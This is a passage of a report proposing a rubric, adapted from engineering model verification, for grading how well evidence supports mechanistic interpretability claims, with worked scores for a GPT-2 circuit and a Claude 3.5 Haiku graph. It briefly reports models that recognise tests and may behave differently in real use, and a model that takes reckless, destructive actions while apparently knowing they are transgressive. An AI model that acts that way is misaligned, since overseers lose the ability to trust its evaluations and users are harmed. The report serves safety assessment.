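Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, ask for disclosure instead of grades. Identification assumptions are the conditions under which an experimental result points to one particular mechanism. For the indirect-object circuit, they would want the original paper to state the assumptions that the circuit contains every relevant pathway, that patching does not activate a dormant one, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour. They would also want it to test some of these assumptions and explain what would follow if they were false.

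None of the ten papers that Lin and Liu audited had a section on such assumptions. They report the same result for a second sample of 30, but the coders read only abstracts and basic details for those papers, so they couldn't tell whether the main text had such a section. The two coders agreed in only 57 per cent of cases on how far a paper disclosed its assumptions. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.26. Lin and Liu attribute the disagreement to unclear papers, but unclear grading rules could also cause it, as Sandia found with the PCMM.

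*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes five dimensions for comparing methods: faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability. Human interpretability is useful in practice but is poor evidence that an explanation is true, since a network may not use an algorithm that people find easy to follow. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls for claims that are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and finds that many current claims fall short.

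*AgentStripes* (2026), a maturity model for AI agents, rates each of an agent's capabilities from 0 to 3 and separately records the level of evidence for that rating. A strong safeguard that appears only in the documentation gets a rating of 3 with a low evidence level. The evidence level depends only on where the assessors found the supporting text, not on their judgement.

### The claim comes first

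The rubric below, the scores and the required levels are original to this report, and nobody has tested the rubric. It uses Sandia's levels of 0 to 3 but defines each level by artefacts a reviewer can inspect, such as a list, a data file or a record of a test.

Before scoring anything, the assessor needs a short written statement of the claim, which contains:

- the claim in one sentence, with the exact network it concerns
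- whether it is about a correlation, the effect of an intervention, or what would have happened in a particular case
- the quantity of interest, and the method of ablation or patching
- the inputs that the claim covers
- the context of use, including the decision that depends on the claim and the cost of a mistake
- the simplest other method that could inform the same decision, and how well it did

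The second item comes from Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They give the example of a model that refuses some harmful requests. Researchers who can predict refusals from certain activations have found a correlation. If replacing those activations changes the refusal rate, they have shown the effect of an intervention on the prompts they tested. They need stronger evidence to claim that a certain change would have made the model refuse one particular harmful request. Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers often word their claims as if they had the next, stronger kind of evidence.

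The context of use also determines what kind of explanation would help. According to *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), developers may want to know which training data to change, while engineers who run a finished model need explanations of particular errors.

### Seven elements and their levels

| Element | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Omissions | No list of what the explanation leaves out | A list of unexplained components and steps | Measured average effect of the main omissions | The same measurements for each input, including the worst |
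| 2. Tool tests | No test on a known mechanism | A test of the tool, or a close relative, on a network with a built-in mechanism | Tests of the tool itself on several such networks, counting errors, and on random networks | The same, on networks with the complications expected in the real one |
| 3. Stability | One run | Results after changing the seed, the sample or the ablation method | Results after changing each of the three in turn | Results after changing them together, judged by a criterion set in advance |
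| 4. Causal validation | No intervention on the original network | Interventions on the inputs that led to the explanation | Interventions on held-out inputs, compared with random components | The same on inputs chosen to break the explanation, with predictions recorded first |
| 5. Uncertainty and rivals | Single figures, no alternative | The spread of results, and a comparison with another version of the explanation | Confidence intervals, and a test of a different mechanism on the same data | A systematic search for rivals, and a list of those the data can't exclude |
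| 6. Scope | No comparison of tested and claimed inputs | A written comparison, with no tests inside the claimed scope | Tests in part of the claimed scope | Tests throughout the scope, including rare cases that matter for the decision |
| 7. Replication | Outsiders can't repeat the work | Outsiders have the code, data and network they need | Outsiders have repeated the main result | Outsiders have also used their own code and a new test |

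In each row, a claim must satisfy every lower level before it can reach a higher one. Assessors score in whole numbers, give no credit for unfinished work, and do not add the scores into a total. An assessor who gives a 0 must say whether nobody has done any work or the work falls short of level 1, a distinction that Sandia's B61 team found lacking in the PCMM. Where an element has a result, the assessor adds "for", "mixed" or "against" to the score. A team can therefore earn a 3 for carefully showing that its explanation is wrong, and the reader will see both the score and the result.

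Tool tests must use a mechanism that somebody built into the network, because an explanation that researchers inferred with similar tools could contain the same errors. Tracr's compiled networks qualify, and so should the 86 partly synthetic transformers in InterpBench, a benchmark that Lan and colleagues recommend for this purpose.

Stability needs its own element because interpretability tools can produce different results for the same network. Lan and colleagues cite evidence that sparse autoencoders trained from different random seeds can find different features. Lin and Liu cite a study in which about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one.

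An example from Lee and colleagues shows why the rubric requires rival explanations. Suppose that every man in the data is a doctor and every doctor is a man, and that a neuron makes a translation model choose the masculine form in Spanish. The neuron might detect doctors, which would suggest bias, or it might detect men, which would not. Both explanations fit every example. To tell them apart, researchers need sentences about women doctors or men in other jobs, which the original data lacks. More data of the same kind would narrow the error bars but would not rule out either explanation.

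The levels for scope follow the sub-element that Sandia added in 2013. Scope mattered in a case that Lee and colleagues report, where a feature for refusing requests, found in text formatted as chat, failed to generalise to ordinary web text.

### A stricter cap

If T is the level for tool tests and V the level for causal validation, then

V ≤ T + 1.

If nobody has tested a claim's tools on a known mechanism, the claim can score at most 1 for validation. To score 3 for validation, it needs a 2 for tool tests. Under the PCMM, a claim with untested tools could score 2 for validation, and there is no cap once both verification scores reach 1.

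The stricter rule is justified because interpretability researchers often use the same kind of tool to find a mechanism and to check it. The bracket's designers, by contrast, check their simulation against a strain gauge, which has no mesh and so can't share the simulation's numerical error. If patching activates a route that the network normally doesn't use, it can suggest a false mechanism and then appear to confirm it. An even stricter rule, V ≤ T, would give no credit to an intervention on the original network until somebody had tested the tool elsewhere. That seems excessive, because changing a network and seeing its answer change as predicted is some evidence by itself.

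### Two claims scored

The circuit claim is that 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small use the three-step algorithm to choose the right name in English sentences where one of two names is repeated. The narrower surrogate claim is that Claude 3.5 Haiku, when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, reaches "Austin" partly through an intermediate step that represents Texas. The context of use for both is exploratory research. The scores are based on the original papers and later studies by other groups.

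| Element | Circuit in GPT-2 small | Surrogate graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 2. The authors listed what they couldn't explain, and measured the effect of omitting the other heads and removing MLP layers. | 1. The authors list error terms and fixed attention patterns, but their scores measure only the error terms. |
| Tool tests | 1, for. Related circuit finders worked on compiled networks, but nobody tested the hand-guided search that found the heads. | 0, short. A similar tool partly matched a known mechanism in GPT-2 small, but researchers had inferred that mechanism. |
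| Stability | 2, against. Changing the ablation method or the prompts altered the score, and retrained copies of the network needed different numbers of heads. | 0, none. The graph comes from one trained transcoder, with no second training run for comparison. |
| Causal validation | 2, mixed. The circuit beat most random circuits in tests, but failed three stricter tests. | 1, for. Swapping Texas for California inside Haiku changed the answer to "Sacramento", on the prompt that produced the graph. |
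| Uncertainty and rivals | 1, mixed. The authors compared a version with 13 heads, but it used the same algorithm. | 0, short. The graph shows a direct shortcut beside the Texas step, but gives no range for either contribution. |
| Scope | 2. The tests used sentences built from templates and a few variants, not ordinary text. | 3. The claim covers one prompt, and the authors tested that prompt. |
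| Replication | 3, mixed. Several groups used their own code and designed new tests. | 0, short. Outsiders can't inspect Haiku's activations, and the similar result in Gemma 2 concerns a different network. |

The low scores don't mean the Texas step is false. The circuit scores higher mainly because outsiders can access the whole network, and several groups have tested the claim since it appeared in 2022. A claim about Gemma 2, whose weights are public, could reach at least level 1 for replication.

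The surrogate's score of 3 for scope would mislead anyone who saw it without the claim it rates. For the broader claim that Haiku generally answers two-step questions this way, the score would be 2 at most. Ameisen and colleagues also drew their published case studies from the quarter of prompts where the method worked well, so these successes would be weaker evidence for the broader claim than they appear.

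Another assessor could reasonably change some of these scores. Someone who accepts the inferred mechanism in GPT-2 small would raise the surrogate's tool tests to 1, and someone who regards the 13-head version as a different mechanism might give the circuit a 2 for rivals. A useful first trial would have several assessors score the same evidence separately and would report the range of their scores.

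The cap doesn't lower either validation score, but both are already as high as it allows. Even with more interventions on Haiku, the surrogate's score can't rise until somebody tests its tool on a built-in mechanism. The circuit also needs better tool tests to reach level 3, ideally on networks that contain backup heads.

### Where the engineering comparison breaks down

Interpretability researchers can test their claims more easily than engineers can. The bracket's designers can measure stress only where they have put gauges, and each test uses up a bracket. Researchers with access to a network can record every activation, change any of them and repeat the experiment thousands of times at low cost. Weapons laboratories often have to accept a low score for scope because they can't run the test, but a developer with full access to its own model has less reason to accept one.

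But interpretability researchers have nothing like the equations of elasticity. They can list every arithmetic operation that produced a network's answer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this list the "straightforward explanation" and say it is accurate but too complex to be a good one. Researchers have no accepted theory for choosing larger units to describe instead, or for predicting what those units will do on new inputs. Without such a theory, they also have no close counterpart to refining a mesh, where the results approach a definite answer at a known rate. A transcoder with more features may reproduce the network's outputs better while its internal steps become less faithful to the network's.

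Average agreement is also a poor measure of rare failures. Suppose an explanation predicts a model's behaviour correctly on 1,000 randomly chosen inputs. If p is the true failure rate, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.003. So at 95 per cent confidence, the test can't exclude a failure rate of about 3 in 1,000, or 3,000 failures in a million uses.

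A method called compact proofs goes further by turning an explanation into a proof that the network's accuracy on a given set of inputs is at least a certain level. This is the closest the field has to the error bounds that Szabó wants from engineers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider it promising but say nobody knows how to get informative bounds for much larger models.

The calculation with 1,000 inputs assumes that the model treats a test like any other use. A bracket responds to the same load in the same way on a test rig and in a landing, but some language models can distinguish tests from real use. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that the model of that name can often do so "even when this awareness is not verbalized". Such a model might behave well in all 1,000 tests and badly in use, and more tests of the same kind would not reveal the difference. Researchers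 hope to detect this from the model's activations, but they have usually checked their detection tools on test inputs too.

### From exploratory research to a safety claim

How much evidence a claim needs depends on its use, as under V&V 40. The next table proposes minimum levels for three uses.

| Element | Exploratory research | Supporting evidence for a safety claim | Main evidence for a safety claim |
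|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Tool tests | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Stability | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Causal validation | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Uncertainty and rivals | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Scope | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Replication | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The first column sets low requirements because a wrong idea in exploratory work mostly wastes other researchers' time. Both scored claims meet them. As supporting evidence for a safety claim, the circuit would score too low on tool tests and rivals, and the surrogate would score too low on everything except scope. Claims about today's most capable models probably can't meet the requirements for main evidence, because level 3 for scope requires tests of how a model behaves when it doesn't detect that it is being tested. A claim that meets the required levels also needs results that support it.

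Developers already cite interpretability in system cards, the reports on testing and risks that they publish with new models. In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goal. The company added that its interpretability analyses indicate the model is "aware that these actions are transgressive" while it takes them.

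An assessor would first need to know what "aware" means here. It could mean that features associated with wrongdoing are active during these actions, which is a correlation. It could also mean that these features affect what the model does, which requires an intervention to show. Lan and colleagues advise researchers to prefer such operational descriptions to human-like ones.

*White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on the card for the earlier Mythos Preview, gives an example of such evidence. Anthropic automatically flagged training transcripts in which certain features were active at the 99th percentile. A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active on words like "dishonest" when the model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them.

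That is a good reason to read the transcript, but the feature may respond to any text about wrongdoing rather than to the model's view of its own action. Researchers could check whether the feature is equally active when the model summarises a novel about a dishonest banker. They could also suppress it and see whether the model still empties the files. To reach level 2 on tool tests, they would first need to show that the method finds built-in mechanisms in several networks and doesn't find similar ones in random networks.

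The required levels also depend on whether the finding raises or lowers concern about the model. If Anthropic monitors Mythos 5 more closely because of signs of awareness, a mistake leads to some unnecessary monitoring, and the levels for exploratory research may be enough. If a developer finds no such signs and concludes that a destructive action was an innocent error, a mistake could leave a dangerous model in use. That conclusion needs at least the levels for supporting evidence, and those for main evidence if little else supports it.

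*Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card*, a critique of another Anthropic card, similarly concludes that some reassuring verdicts are more confident than the methods justify. It praises the card as thorough and honest about its limits, and does not claim that the model is unsafe.

Interpretability evidence may also become part of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes it as a type of evidence that can explain why behaviour is safe or unsafe. The evidence has to meet criteria such as independence, coverage and reproducibility. These correspond roughly to the rubric's elements for replication, scope and stability, so assessors could use the rubric's levels to grade how well the evidence meets each criterion.

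### The pragmatic alternative

Some researchers would rather judge interpretability by what people can do with it. Nanda (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, says his team at Google DeepMind has moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks. It now works directly on safety problems and measures its progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for a safety goal. Wiblin, who interviewed him, reports that Nanda considers the most ambitious vision of mechanistic interpretability "probably dead".

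The pragmatic approach has an important advantage over any rubric for explanations, because the result of a task doesn't depend on what researchers consider a good explanation. Under such a rubric, a team could earn high levels for a detailed account of a circuit even if nobody ever used the account. The team at DeepMind also recommends trying simple methods first, such as prompting a model or reading its written reasoning, and adding complexity only when they fail. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda cites Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model's awareness of being tested, where simple steering worked better than more complex methods. The rubric borrows this idea by requiring researchers to name the simplest alternative method and its result for each claim.

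Critics of the approach worry mostly about the proxies. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* broadly supports the change but warns of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people optimise for it. Suppose a team steers a model so that it mentions being tested in 1 per cent of transcripts instead of 20. The proxy has improved, but the model may still recognise the tests without mentioning them. According to *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, researchers who pursue both understanding and a metric will end up prioritising the metric. A commenter on Nanda's post objected instead that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories before developing them.

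Joshi and colleagues accept that methods can work in practice without a full explanation. They argue that causal analysis can help identify when those methods should also work in new conditions.

Practical success is the better test when people can measure the outcome they care about. If a model gives wrong dosages and a change to its activations stops the errors on a large, representative set of new questions, a hospital gains little from also knowing the complete circuit. Many safety claims, however, concern outcomes that nobody can measure directly, such as whether a model would behave differently if it believed nobody was watching. A proxy task can't settle such a claim unless researchers have some other reason to think the proxy tracks the outcome, such as evidence about the mechanism.

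The two approaches can share some experiments. One team could train a hidden behaviour into a model and ask a second team, which isn't told what the behaviour is, to find it. The second team's success rate would be a practical result and would show whether interpretability tools did better than talking to the model. If the first team also knew which components produced the behaviour, the exercise would count as a tool test under the rubric. The main uncertainty is whether planted behaviours are easier to find than those that develop during ordinary training.
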